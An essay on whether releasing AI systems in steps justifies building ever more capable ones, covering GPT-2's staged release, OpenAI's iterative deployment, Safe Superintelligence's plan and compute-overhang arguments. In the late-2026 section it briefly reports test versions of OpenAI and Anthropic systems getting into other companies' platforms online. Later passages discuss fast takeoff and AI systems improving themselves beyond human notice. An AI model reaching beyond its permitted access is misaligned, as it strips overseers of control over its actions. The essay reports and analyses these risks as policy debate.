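# Whether incremental deployment of AI justifies frontier capabilities research

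## What the question is and where it came from

Incremental deployment is the practice of releasing each new and more capable AI system as it becomes ready, instead of working in private until a final one exists. OpenAI calls it iterative deployment. It argued in 2023 and again in 2025 that this is the safest way to reach very powerful AI, because people can discover each system's problems while the damage is still small and apply what they learn to the next. Even some of OpenAI's critics accept a version of this argument. The harder question is whether, if it is safer for powerful AI to arrive in steps, a laboratory has a reason to build the next step as well as to release what it has already built.

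The claim that releasing AI in steps is safer than a sudden jump is easily mistaken for an argument for building the next model now. It compares two ways of reaching the same capabilities, with and without releases along the way, and both involve doing the research. A laboratory that skips this year's release and goes on training still ends up with next year's model. So even if steps are far safer than a jump, it remains open whether to take the next one now, in five years or never. The case for building it now needs a further premise, such as that a less careful developer will build it anyway, that waiting will make the eventual jump bigger, or that safety researchers are stuck until they have a stronger model to study. Each of these premises has defenders, and each could be false even if steps are safer.

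### The terms

Capabilities research is work that makes AI systems able to do more. One example is the development of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) describes as a direct scale-up of its predecessor, with over ten times as many parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and over ten times as much training text. Safety research has other aims, such as testing for dangerous abilities or making a model refuse harmful requests. The two overlap, since a method that gets a model to follow instructions better also makes it a better product.

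A frontier model is one at or near the highest general capability reached so far. Models don't usually stay at the frontier for long. By August 2019, six months after GPT-2's debut, the chip company Nvidia had trained a model of the same type with more than five times the parameters.

Alignment means getting an AI system to act as its developers and users intend, including in situations its training did not cover. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* defines it more broadly, counting behaviour as misaligned when it departs from "relevant human values, instructions, goals, or intent". These can conflict, since a system might follow its user's instructions perfectly and harm everyone else, but the narrower meaning is enough for most of the dispute over deployment.

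Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it. A slow takeoff might last years, with time to release several generations of systems and reflect on each before the next. A fast one might take months or less. The usual reason for expecting a fast takeoff is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, so that each generation shortens the wait for the next. Takeoff speed matters to incremental deployment because the method needs time between releases.

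### Three practices that people call gradual

Writers use "gradual", "staged" and "iterative" almost interchangeably, for three practices that have different consequences for research.

In a staged release, a developer gives people access to a finished model in steps. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) sets out six levels of access, from fully closed to fully open, and staged release is one of them. Irene Solaiman, a policy researcher, wrote that developers can use the time between stages to watch for malicious users and study possible harms. She noted that the wait has no standard length, and that serious research on social effects takes at least weeks and sometimes years. Developers do not always get that long. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, on a hosted service before releasing the weights, the trained parameters with which anyone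 can run a copy, but the weights leaked after 12 days.

OpenAI uses "iterative deployment" to mean releasing each new model to the general public in turn. Each increment is a different system, more capable than the one before.

Developers can also give selected users access first. Moon (2026) reported in *OpenAI launches a limited preview of GPT-5.6* that OpenAI opened the model to a "small group of trusted partners" in June 2026. In November, OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a model for finding and exploiting security flaws, to a few vetted customers, with wider access to follow over some weeks, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber With 'Critical' Cybersecurity Rating*. Vetting works best when the model stays on the developer's servers, where the developer can monitor users and cut them off. Solaiman pointed out that approved users can pass on copies of a downloadable model.

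A developer that picks its own early testers can also drop the ones whose findings it dislikes. For that reason, *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a Stanford report, proposed a neutral "staged release board" to choose the testers. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) objects that developers still make all these decisions about their own interfaces, and proposes that regulators make them instead.

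Of the three practices, only general release of each new model requires new capabilities research. In a staged release, the research is finished before the first stage begins, so a laboratory could complete every stage, learn all it could, and never train another model. Selecting users doesn't require a new model either. In November 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, released Claude Fable 5.2 for general sale and Claude Mythos 5.2 only to organisations that pass a verification programme. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) describes them as the same underlying model, with fewer safeguards on cybersecurity and biology in the restricted version. GPT-6 Cyber is a less clear example because OpenAI built it for a dangerous speciality, but vetting users did not require OpenAI to build it.

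General release differs from staged release and vetted testing because it can continue only if someone builds the next system. So if staged release works well, or vetted testers catch a serious problem, that is a reason to release carefully, but not by itself a reason to train a stronger system.

### GPT-2 and the argument over what it meant

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. The company had trained the model on 8 million web pages to predict the next word, and it could continue a prompt with paragraphs of plausible English. It succeeded about half the time on familiar topics and sometimes made odd errors, such as describing fires burning under water. OpenAI had four sizes of the model and published only the smallest, because it worried that people would use the larger ones to write misleading news, impersonate others online and mass-produce abuse and spam. It called the decision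 an experiment and said it was not sure it was right.

The rest followed at intervals of about three months.

| 2019 | Size released to everyone | What came with it |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | a technical paper and code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | sample outputs from all four sizes; the two larger models went to selected partners |
| August | 774 million | a template contract for sharing models with researchers |
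| November | 1.5 billion | a program for detecting GPT-2's text |

(OpenAI's earliest posts give the three smaller sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million, a counting error that it later corrected.)

OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages and gave selected users early access. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), OpenAI's report on the release, explained that the delay gave the company time to analyse risks between stages and to use findings from the smaller models in deciding about the larger ones. The delay also gave researchers time to work on countermeasures, and the public time to get used to doubting what it reads.

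Releasing GPT-2 in stages did produce findings. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of its text out of 10. The 355-million-parameter model scored 6.07, the 774-million-parameter model 6.72 and the largest 6.91. The last gain was small, which made OpenAI more willing to publish the full version. A centre on terrorism and extremism at the Middlebury Institute showed that further training on chosen texts could make GPT-2 produce propaganda for any of four ideologies. OpenAI's detector caught about 95% of the largest model's output, short of the 99.9% or more that OpenAI had said in August a working system would probably need.

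OpenAI also reported no strong evidence of misuse. That finding is limited because the monitoring covered public forums, where Solaiman and colleagues conceded that capable criminals and governments would not show up. The company also could not have withheld the model for long, since by August it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. The Stanford report concluded that by the final stage, testing had exposed some of the model's abilities and limits "but by no means all".

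Many academics thought at the time that OpenAI was exaggerating the danger or seeking publicity. Early in 2025, OpenAI partly agreed with them. In its post on safety and alignment, it wrote that it used to picture artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can match or beat people at all cognitive tasks, as arriving at a single moment. If AGI came that suddenly, the only way to prepare would be to rehearse, and to treat today's systems with "outsized caution relative to their apparent power". OpenAI said it had taken this approach with GPT-2. It now expected a continuous series of increasingly useful systems, and thought the way to make the next one safe was to learn from the current one.

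Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research and the second author of the 2019 report, objected. Nolan (2025) quoted his reply in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*. Brundage wrote that the release of GPT-2 "was 100% consistent" with iterative deployment and foreshadowed it, because OpenAI had released the model in stages and shared lessons at each step. He also wrote that none of the caution rested on expecting a sudden AGI.

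The 2019 documents mostly support Brundage's account of the company's motives. The February announcement is about the misuse of this particular model and does not mention AGI. The later report's reasons were to learn from one model before releasing a bigger one and to give society time to adapt, which are similar to the reasons OpenAI gave for iterative deployment six years afterwards. In support of OpenAI's version, other developers had released larger models by November 2019, and OpenAI still kept to its timetable to give the field "a test case of a full staged release process". That was a rehearsal, but a company can rehearse for stronger models without believing that they will arrive overnight. Neither side is neutral, since Brundage was defending his own work and, as The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory* remarked, the new outlook suits OpenAI's commercial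 strategy.

Still, "100% consistent" goes too far. GPT-2's staged release and iterative deployment both involve releasing a little, seeing what happens, and then deciding what to do next, but iterative deployment also requires building new models. GPT-2's staged release would have been just as complete and instructive if OpenAI had never built GPT-3. Whichever account of the company's motives is right, the episode is a precedent for releasing models carefully, not for building more of them.

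Brundage worried most about the burden of proof. He read the 2025 post as treating concerns as alarmist until someone produces overwhelming evidence of imminent danger, with the company free to "just keep shipping" in the meantime. He called that a very dangerous mentality for advanced systems.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, drew a related lesson from the same history. He argued that nobody knew in February 2019 that GPT-2 was harmless, and that releasing it in stages let OpenAI test the worry while it could still stop. He supports iterative deployment at present, with precautions, but only if developers use it partly to find out when to stop. His account needs correcting on one point, because OpenAI could not recall the weights it had already published and, at each stage, could only stop the release of the next larger model.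 Mowshowitz himself says more generally that a developer that keeps its model on its own servers has far better options when something goes wrong, and so can take bigger steps.

### Late 2026, and what divides the sides

New frontier models now appear every few weeks. In November 2026, according to TecAdmin's list, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on the 9th, Google released Gemini 4 Carbon on the 10th, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on the 17th. Laboratories have also begun to hold some models back. OpenAI confirmed in late September that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn’t quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). It released the model's successor seven weeks later. Anthropic postponed the main training run of its next flagship by at least six weeks, according to UA.News' *A six-week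 pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), which delays capabilities research itself rather than just the release of a model.

The dispute depends on four questions. The first is whether lessons from a released model hold for a stronger one. Robert Trager, who co-directs the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, told Nolan that iterative deployment works best with very frequent releases and minor changes between them, and he was not convinced that OpenAI's steps would be so small. The second is whether safety research needs more capable models or still has plenty to learn from existing ones. The third is whether society adapts between releases, now that the gap is often shorter than the three months that separated one size of GPT-2 from the next. The fourth is how strong the case for learning through release remains if the harm comes earlier, while a model is still in training or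 testing. This last question is no longer hypothetical, since OpenAI and Anthropic have both reported incidents in which test versions of their systems got into other companies' platforms online, as Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) recounts.

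## The case for learning by releasing each system in turn

OpenAI set out its case for incremental deployment in *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), published a few months after it launched ChatGPT. It argued that planning "in a vacuum" was very difficult because most expert predictions about AI had been wrong so far and the best decisions would depend on the path the technology took. It proposed to learn by deploying weaker systems first, which would reduce the number of "one shot to get it right" situations, in which developers get only one attempt at a very powerful system.

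OpenAI expected to get better at making models do what people want. Its early example was the shift from the first version of GPT-3, which continued whatever text it received, to InstructGPT and ChatGPT, which follow instructions. It did not say how much of that improvement came from releasing GPT-3 rather than building it. OpenAI also expected that if AI arrived gradually, people could find out for themselves what is good and bad about it, governments could regulate it and economies could adjust, all "while the stakes are relatively low".

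In its 2025 post on safety and alignment, OpenAI added that if AI improves continuously, "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". Someone who expects a sudden jump has much less reason to agree. OpenAI compared the launch of ChatGPT to a Rorschach test, because people who expected a jump thought it had set safety back, while people who expected continuous progress thought it was a chance to learn. OpenAI also wrote that laboratory experiments are not enough, and that it assesses its models before and after release.

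The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel made a similar argument from engineering in a November 2025 interview with Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist. Patel said he could not think of another field in which engineers had made their product safer mostly by thinking about how to make it safe. Aeroplanes crash less often per mile than they did decades ago, and bugs in the Linux operating system are harder to find. He credited this mostly to people using them, noticing the failures and fixing them.

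### The argument in steps

OpenAI never numbered its premises, but its two posts amount to something like this:

1. Theory and laboratory tests cannot reveal in advance all the ways in which a powerful AI system will fail or people will misuse it.
2. Releasing a system to the public reveals some of the problems that testing missed.
3. Weaker systems do less damage when they fail, so there is still a chance to correct the mistake.
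4. Much of what developers learn from one system holds for the next, if the next is only a little stronger.
5. People and institutions adapt better to several small changes than to one large one.
6. Therefore, a developer that is going to build very powerful AI should release weaker systems along the way, instead of keeping everything private until the end.

It is hard to dispute that release reveals problems that testing misses, since the public will try things no team of testers would think of. It is less certain that the lessons carry over to later systems. OpenAI itself wrote in 2025 that insights from earlier models are "useful but not definitive" for future ones. The argument also assumes that the gaps between releases are long enough for anyone to use the lessons.

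David Robinson disputed the idea that early failures do little harm. In his three and a half years at OpenAI, he helped draft its Preparedness Framework (the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities) and oversaw the safety reports for 12 frontier launches. In October 2026 he explained in *The Atlantic* why he had resigned. He wrote that iterative deployment "guarantees periodic failures" and that the stakes of those failures grow with the systems, as quoted in Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Safety Lead Quits, Warns Company's Culture Is ‘Broken’*. He thinks AI companies now need "something much closer to perfection the first time", according to an excerpt in Drudge Retort's *AI Safety Employee Quits, Calls for Nuclear-Level Safeguards*.

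Robinson can grant that releases teach developers a great deal and still object to the harm they might cause. He would like AI companies to run more like nuclear plants or busy airports, with layers of safeguards so that one person's error cannot cause a disaster. He and Patel both draw on aviation, yet they reach nearly opposite conclusions. They could both be right about aviation. The industry did learn from its crashes, but only because each crash did limited damage and left others able to investigate it. A failure of very powerful AI might not be so contained. If so, the argument for learning by release is strongest for weak systems and weakens as systems improve, even though the method is meant to lead to very powerful ones.

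### When OpenAI would change course

OpenAI wrote in 2023 that deployment might come to do more harm than good by empowering malicious actors, disrupting society and the economy, or accelerating an unsafe race. In that case, it said, "we would significantly change our plans around continuous deployment".

This concession is real but vague, because OpenAI did not say how anyone would measure the balance of benefit and harm, or who would judge that it had shifted. The clause also covers only deployment, so a company could honour it by ending public releases and training ever stronger models in private, which is the outcome the rest of the argument warns against. Elsewhere in the statement, OpenAI thought that two limits on building models might become important at some point: independent review before training, and an agreement among the most advanced developers to limit how fast they increase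 the computing power used for new models.

The 2025 version is, if anything, narrower, because the interim options it lists apply only to a model that already exists. OpenAI said that if a model's risks became unacceptable even relative to its benefits, it would work hard to reduce them so that people could still have the benefits. In the meantime, it might test the model in a secure setting, restrict it to trusted users, or release tools the AI had developed without releasing the AI itself.

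That changed in September 2026, when OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before a developer continues any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model improves through trial and reward. Ideally the documentation would amount to a safety case, the kind of evidence-based argument about risk used in aviation and nuclear power, although OpenAI described that standard as an aspiration. That month OpenAI also wrote that "we should not pursue" fully autonomous recursive self-improvement "unless and until it can be done safely", as quoted in Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*. Unlike the 2023 clause, these are limits on capabilities research itself, but OpenAI would mostly apply them to itself, at least until a government or an outside auditor has the power to enforce them.

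### From releasing in steps to building the next one

The conclusion of the numbered argument applies only to "a developer that is going to build very powerful AI", so someone could accept every premise and comply with the conclusion by building nothing. The conclusion can even count against building. If a developer can't safely release its next system and shouldn't build in private, it shouldn't build that system yet.

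OpenAI has a separate reason to build AI, the good it expects AI to do. It wrote in 2023 that the upside is so great that stopping development forever is neither possible nor desirable. But someone can oppose stopping forever and still favour a ten-year delay, so OpenAI also needs a premise about what would be lost by delaying.

Scott Alexander, a blogger who had criticised OpenAI for neglecting safety, tried to supply the missing premises in *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* on Astral Codex Ten. He had not asked the company and was guessing from debates he had heard, but the premises he suggested are still the main ones.

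If researchers hold back now while computing power keeps growing (a compute overhang), a later system might go from manageable to unmanageable very quickly, so making the discoveries early might be safer. Alexander made a related argument that going faster now might lengthen the gap between the first frightening accident and the first truly dangerous system from, say, five months to five years, giving governments time to respond.

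Another possible premise is that safety research needs stronger models. OpenAI wrote in 2023 that its best safety work had come from working with its most capable models. If that is true, it is a reason to build a stronger model but not to release it, since a laboratory could train the model and let safety researchers study it without ever selling access. So this premise could justify frontier research, but only through a different argument from the one about learning through public use.

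The last candidate is that others will build it anyway. On its own this is weak, since it doesn't show that the world is better off when two companies do something dangerous instead of one. Alexander gave a stronger version. Suppose the careful developers are two years ahead of the careless ones. They can use up that lead by slowing down whenever they like, but only once. Two extra years studying how to stop a chatbot from swearing are worth much less than two studying a system that could invent weapons. So the careful developers should go at full speed now and save the lead for later.

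That argument is valid only if the lead lasts and the leader uses it well. Alexander doubted both. He pointed out that DeepMind had thought it was establishing a lead before OpenAI caught up. OpenAI then thought the same, and within months Google, Facebook and Anthropic had comparable language models. In his view, this research gave no company a commanding lead and shortened the time everyone had left. Even a company that kept its lead would have to use it for safety at the critical moment, when it could instead be selling lucrative products.

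OpenAI's charter commits it to stop competing with, and start helping, a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. By OpenAI's own account, then, a rival's progress is a reason to race only if OpenAI considers that rival careless. Alexander called the clause a great start, but asked who decides which rivals are careless and what counts as AGI.

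### Release, then wait

Alexander's main objection was that OpenAI's argument, as written, supports a policy quite unlike the one OpenAI was following. A developer that wanted society to adjust to each system would release one, wait until society had fully adapted and alignment researchers had learned everything they could from it, and then release another. OpenAI had launched ChatGPT in late November 2022, helped Microsoft launch its Bing chatbot the following February and was planning to announce GPT-4 within months. Alexander wrote that nobody thought society had even partially adapted to any of these. In his view, OpenAI was gradualist only in that it was not doing lots of research in secret and then releasing it all at once. He thought many plans were better than either that or full speed.

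The objection works on OpenAI's own premises. If the benefit of releasing in steps comes from learning and adapting, which take time, then a developer that shortens the time between steps gives up some of that benefit. A developer can also hold back an unsafe model without slowing its releases. OpenAI launched a mid-range model, GPT-6.1 Sol, one day after it scrapped GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches GPT-6.1 Sol at one-fifth the price after scrapping Astra upgrade*. Sol ranked below the existing flagship, so it hardly gave the world anything new to adapt to, but Astra's successor did when it followed in November.

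Alexander did not discuss what happens if a developer keeps training between releases. If it waits two years, the next system the public sees will be stronger by two years of progress, which is a smaller version of the jump that waiting was meant to prevent. For release-and-wait to keep the steps small, the developer has to slow its research along with its releases, so the policy is an argument for pacing capabilities research.

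OpenAI's best reply is to question the words "fully" and "everything". Society arguably still hasn't fully adapted to social media, so a developer that waited for full adaptation might never release a second system. A more reasonable test is how much people would learn from another month of waiting. They probably learn a little less from each month with the same system, and eventually they would learn more from a month with a slightly stronger one. The next release should come around that point, which could be long before everyone has finished adapting.

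OpenAI can also point out that one company cannot make society wait by holding back alone, because its users may get the next system from a competitor. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's leaders, made this point in a post, according to the AI-assisted news summary *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). They proposed rules requiring every developer to show adequate safeguards at each of a series of capability thresholds before going further. They left open where the first threshold should be and how a company would pass the check.

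The last part of the reply is that OpenAI does wait when safety requires it. Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, wrote in September 2026 that AI development should move as quickly as confidence in safety allows. He favoured continued building, with stronger alignment and oversight, and coordinated slowdowns when developers need time to gain that confidence (Kumari, *OpenAI urges caution as AI development shows signs of self-improvement*). A few weeks later, a spokesperson answered Robinson's criticism by saying that "we pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down" (The Indian Express, *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*).

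This reply defeats the literal version of release-and-wait, but anyone who makes it also grants most of what Alexander wanted. If development may go only as fast as confidence in safety allows, releasing one system does not justify building the next. The safeguards must have caught up, and somebody has to check that they have. Appealing to competition does not help, because competition is a much better reason for shared rules than for one company to press on without them.

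The reply also leaves out half of the original promise. In 2023 OpenAI said that a gradual transition would give people, policymakers and institutions time to adapt. Pachocki's rule makes the next system wait for confidence in its safety, which depends on the model and its developer, so the rule gives no extra time to a parliament still drafting its law on last year's systems.

### Building in private and releasing once

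Sutskever left OpenAI and in June 2024 founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy on the opposite plan, according to Constellation Research's *Safe Superintelligence Inc. launches* (2024). SSI described itself as a "straight-shot" laboratory with "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence", meaning an AI system that far surpasses people. It would sell nothing before that, so that product cycles and short-term commercial pressure could not distort the work.

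SSI's founders planned to advance capabilities "as fast as possible while making sure our safety always remains ahead". So SSI agrees with OpenAI about building more capable systems but disagrees about release, which shows in practice that the two questions are separate.

Under this plan, SSI forgoes everything that OpenAI hopes to learn from the public. No outside user finds the failures that SSI's own tests missed, and nobody outside can easily tell whether safety is in fact ahead of capabilities. But SSI avoids the race that OpenAI listed among the dangers of deployment. Sutskever acknowledged in the interview that a release is useful to competitors. Even if they can't tell how a new system works, they learn that something different is possible and start trying to figure it out.

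By then he was less sure of the plan. When Patel asked whether SSI still meant to go straight for superintelligence, he answered, "Maybe." He still saw a lot of merit in staying out of what he called the rat race, which forces companies into difficult trade-offs. But he said SSI might change course because superintelligence might take a long time to build, and because there was a lot of value in having the most powerful AI out in the world where people could see it. Later he said, "I now place more importance on AI being deployed incrementally and in advance." He added that this change of mind might affect the company's plans.

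Sutskever's reason for supporting release was different from OpenAI's, though people sometimes treat his change of mind as an endorsement of its argument. OpenAI mainly wants to find out how its systems fail and to give people time to adjust. Sutskever said that reading an essay on what AI will be able to do has nothing like the effect of watching an AI do it, and he thought most people who work on AI can't picture the future systems either. He predicted that as AI becomes visibly powerful, its developers will become "much more paranoid" about safety, fierce rivals will start to cooperate on it, and governments and the public will want to act. If he is right, release matters chiefly because it frightens people into taking precautions. One striking system might do that as well as a long series, and its developer would not need to have a stronger one in training.

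Sutskever also said that even a straight shot would end in a gradual release, and that the only question was "what is the first thing that you get out of the door". The two strategies differ more than this suggests. OpenAI began with weak systems whose mistakes did limited damage, while SSI would begin with a superintelligence, or something near it. Even if SSI released that system gradually, it would already be dangerous if anything were wrong with it.

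He partly answered this by describing a system like a superintelligent 15-year-old, very eager but fairly ignorant, that would learn each job by doing it. Its deployment would include a period of trial and error. That would keep the early stakes lower, but it would also mean that the system keeps changing after its developers have tested it. Patel pointed out that if copies of such a system learned every job in the economy at once and pooled what they had learned, they might become superintelligent together without further research. Deployment would then itself increase capabilities, so a developer could no longer expect to hold them steady by stopping research after a release.

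SSI may be becoming less insulated from the market. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* reported that an investor, Gavin Baker, said in August 2026 that the company would launch its first language model within days. It also reported that some of SSI's backers were thought to be pressing Sutskever for progress towards a product. That October, Singh's *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* put the company's total funding at $8 billion and said its stated aim was still the single product it had announced in 2024.

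## The case for advancing now to avoid a sudden jump later

Someone who thinks AI should arrive in steps still needs a reason to take the next step now instead of in ten years. In its 2023 statement, OpenAI wrote that AGI could come soon or late, with a slow or fast takeoff afterward, and that many people at the company thought the safest combination was "short timelines and slow takeoff speeds". They thought an early AGI would have less unused computing power to exploit, so the takeoff would probably be slower. They also expected an early arrival to make coordination easier, but didn't say why.

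Few people on either side would choose a fast takeoff, but the two sides disagree about whether starting early makes a slow one more likely. If it doesn't, the shorter timeline leaves less time to prepare.

Alexander tried to reconstruct OpenAI's reasoning on Astral Codex Ten and suggested three ways hurrying now could leave more time later. It could use up the easy discoveries, so that later progress has to wait for bigger computers. It could also give careful developers a lead to use for safety work at the end, or bring forward the first accident that frightens people into acting.

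### Compute overhang

AI improves partly because developers find better methods and partly because they train on more and better chips. If governments ban the training of stronger models but let chip production continue, developers can use all the computing power that has built up in the meantime to train a system when the ban ends. Capabilities would jump, and nobody would have had a chance to study the intermediate systems.

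Opponents of a moratorium on AI research relied heavily on this argument in 2023. Some thought that almost all the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI came from fast takeoffs, and that a pause would make a fast takeoff more likely because most proposals for a pause did not cover hardware. The performance per dollar of graphics chips (GPUs, the main chips used for AI) doubled about every two and a half years between 2006 and 2021. If that continued, better hardware alone would make AI systems run at least 16 times faster after a ten-year pause, and 256 times faster after twenty.

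In an example with invented numbers, developers train one frontier model a year, each on all the computing power they can get, and that power triples annually. Then a halt stops the training of stronger models for two years.

| Computing power behind the strongest model | No halt | Halt, with computing power still growing 3x a year | Halt, with growth falling to 1.3x a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1 | 1 | 1 |
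| After one year | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| After two years, once the halt ends | 9 | 9 | 1.7 |
| Largest single step | 3x | 9x | 1.7x |

Whether a two-year halt leads to a bigger jump afterwards depends mostly on whether it also slows the growth of computing power. If computing power keeps growing 3x a year, the halt replaces two steps of 3x with one of 9x. But companies buy chips with the money they earn, or hope to earn, from AI. If a halt cut off that money and growth fell to 1.3x a year, the first model afterwards would be a smaller step up than in an ordinary year. With these numbers, the next step is bigger than usual only if computing power grows by more than about 1.73x a year during the halt, since 1.73 squared is about 3.

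Even with the 9x step, the halted developers only catch up with where they would have been anyway, so the halt never makes AI more capable on a given date. In the example, the halt gives people one more year before anything stronger than the starting model arrives, but they lose the year they would have spent with the intermediate model. Anyone who argues against a halt because of overhang has to show that losing that year does more harm than the delay does good, and a bigger next step isn't enough to show that.

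Nine times the computing power does not make a model nine times as capable, because returns diminish fairly sharply. Opponents of a pause themselves cite these diminishing returns as a reason to expect a slow takeoff by default. That is a good reason, but diminishing returns also make the jump after a halt less frightening.

### Would the chips keep coming?

The example's 3x is close to the recent growth rate. According to Second Thoughts' essay *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026), the world's installed AI computing power doubles every seven months, which is about 3.3x a year. At that rate, it would grow almost 11x during a two-year halt. That total covers all developers and all uses, though, so no single training run could use all of it.

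Whether such growth would survive a halt is less certain. *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, by the research group AI Impacts, argues that it probably would not, because AI is one of the main markets for GPUs and the only market for TPUs, a type of chip designed for AI. A ban on training better models would reduce demand for better chips.

That was in 2023. By the second quarter of 2026, according to Second Thoughts, AI agents, which can work for minutes or hours on a single request, had pushed demand for computing power above supply. Even four-year-old chips were getting more expensive to rent, and OpenAI had secured plenty of data centre capacity for the next few years. If a halt stopped training but let companies keep selling their existing models, those customers and contracts would remain. Growth would probably not fall to anything like 1.3x, at least at first.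 But the chips would be in use, so a developer that wanted them for a huge training run after the halt would have to take them from paying customers.

A stricter halt could have the opposite effect, because investors who doubted that governments would ever let AI improve again might cancel their orders quickly. In any case, Second Thoughts reports the conventional view that AI will be using most of the world's advanced chipmaking capacity by 2030, after which computing power can't keep growing as fast as it does now. A halt that began then would build up a smaller overhang even if demand stayed high.

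Regulators could also lift a halt gradually, allowing 3x more computing power in the first year afterwards and another 3x in the second, which would turn the jump back into ordinary steps. Opponents of a pause doubt that such an orderly exit would be politically possible. They expect countries outside the agreement to catch up and governments inside it to lift the restrictions in a hurry. Some supporters reply that this is a straw man, because they want the halt to last until permanent rules are ready, not to expire on a fixed date. But a halt meant to be permanent can also collapse, so the worry about a hurried exit still applies.

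### Precedents in other technologies

AI Impacts looked for overhangs in other technologies, meaning cases where a technology improved steadily until something external stopped it, then improved rapidly because an important input had got better in the meantime. The search covered 135 entries in a database of technology costs and production and 21 of its own case studies, several hundred graphs in all.

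It found one close match, the land speed record. Progress stopped in 1939, when the Second World War diverted industry, and did not properly resume until 1963. Meanwhile, engineers developed jet engines for aircraft. Once someone put one in a car, the record rose extremely fast for two years, though not quite to the old trend, and then stalled again. Even this parallel is imperfect, because record-breaking cars make up almost none of the market for jet engines, so the pause in record attempts did not slow jet engine development.

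Other candidates were worse. Progress in optical cables paused and then caught up, but the delay was technical, because the next design needed three changes at once and most earlier ones had needed only one. Prohibition in the United States looked more promising, since other countries kept making alcohol at scale and American industry improved its methods during the ban. AI Impacts could not find comparable costs from before and after, but people drank less after the ban than before it, which does not suggest that alcohol suddenly became much cheaper.

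An overhang could appear only in a technology that something external had stopped and later released. AI Impacts found one partial overhang in several hundred graphs, but it does not say how many of those graphs covered such technologies. If only five did, one partial overhang would not be very reassuring.

Readers suggested another possible case in *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies*, the LessWrong discussion of the search. The Washington Naval Conference led the great powers to all but stop building new battleships between the wars. When the limits ended, the United States built warships rapidly, and by one reader's count its aircraft carrier fleet grew more than eightfold in strength between the start of the Second World War and 1945. Naval tonnage figures checked during the discussion seemed to show an overhang for the American navy and perhaps the Italian one, but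 not for the other great powers, and some of the figures were wrong by a factor of ten. Another participant pointed out that the United States would have built many ships in any war with Japan. The war explains the building at least as well as the end of the treaty does.

 

AI may be the most relevant precedent. Second Thoughts points out that before ChatGPT, factories were already making close to 100 million GPUs a year, mostly for video games, and could easily switch other production lines to AI chips. Once a product created the demand, AI computing power grew a thousandfold from the beginning of 2022. Doubling every seven months would give less than 200x over that time, so either growth was faster at first or the two figures measure different things. This shows that AI can quickly use capacity built for something else. But no ban had held AI back, and the surge began when a company pressed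 ahead and released a popular product.

AI Impacts also suggested why overhangs might be rare. Governments seldom lift a ban completely. In 1974 the US National Academy of Sciences called a temporary halt to experiments with recombinant DNA, and strict guidelines replaced it the next year. A ban also drives away investors and talented staff, and staff take longer than investors to return. AI Impacts concluded that an overhang is plausible enough to worry about, but that progress after a pause would more likely resume at a similar or slower rate, if it resumed at all.

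### Methods nobody has found yet

Alexander's version of the argument concerns undiscovered methods more than spare chips. He imagined an AI with an IQ of 200, which people could probably handle and learn from, and one with an IQ of 1,000, which they might not be able to handle. The longer the world spends between the two, the better. If researchers find the easy improvements now, getting from the first to the second will require buying far more computing power, which is slow and hard to hide. If they leave those improvements undiscovered, the first AI could find them itself and reach the higher level before anyone noticed.

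Advancing now could prevent a sudden jump later only if the easy improvements run out. Each improvement also brings the first AI closer, so researchers have to find most of them before it arrives, or they will have sped up its arrival for nothing. The easy improvements don't seem close to running out. Second Thoughts reports that the big American laboratories are still cutting the cost of a given level of AI capability by a factor of ten each year. Better methods probably don't explain the whole decline, but it would probably be slower if the easy improvements were nearly exhausted.

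A halt on large training runs would not stop the search for better methods either. One participant in *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies* expected developers to spend a pause perfecting everything the rules still allowed, from specialised chips to systems that combine many small models, then to put it all together when the limit was lifted. If better methods doubled what a given amount of computing power could do each year (again an invented number), the 9x step after two years in the example above would become 36x, and the 1.7x step would become almost 7x. So slower chip growth does not guarantee a small jump if research on methods continues during the halt.

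Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reject the whole approach in *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that intelligence probably has thresholds. The change from chimpanzee to human intelligence was gradual, but far too quick for other animals to adapt. An AI that needed a large share of the world's computing power might likewise be just clever enough to design better algorithms and chips, and soon there could be a thousand more like it. They also point out that training an AI may take far more hardware than running it. When training ends, the same chips can run many copies, so a developer can create an overhang without pausing.

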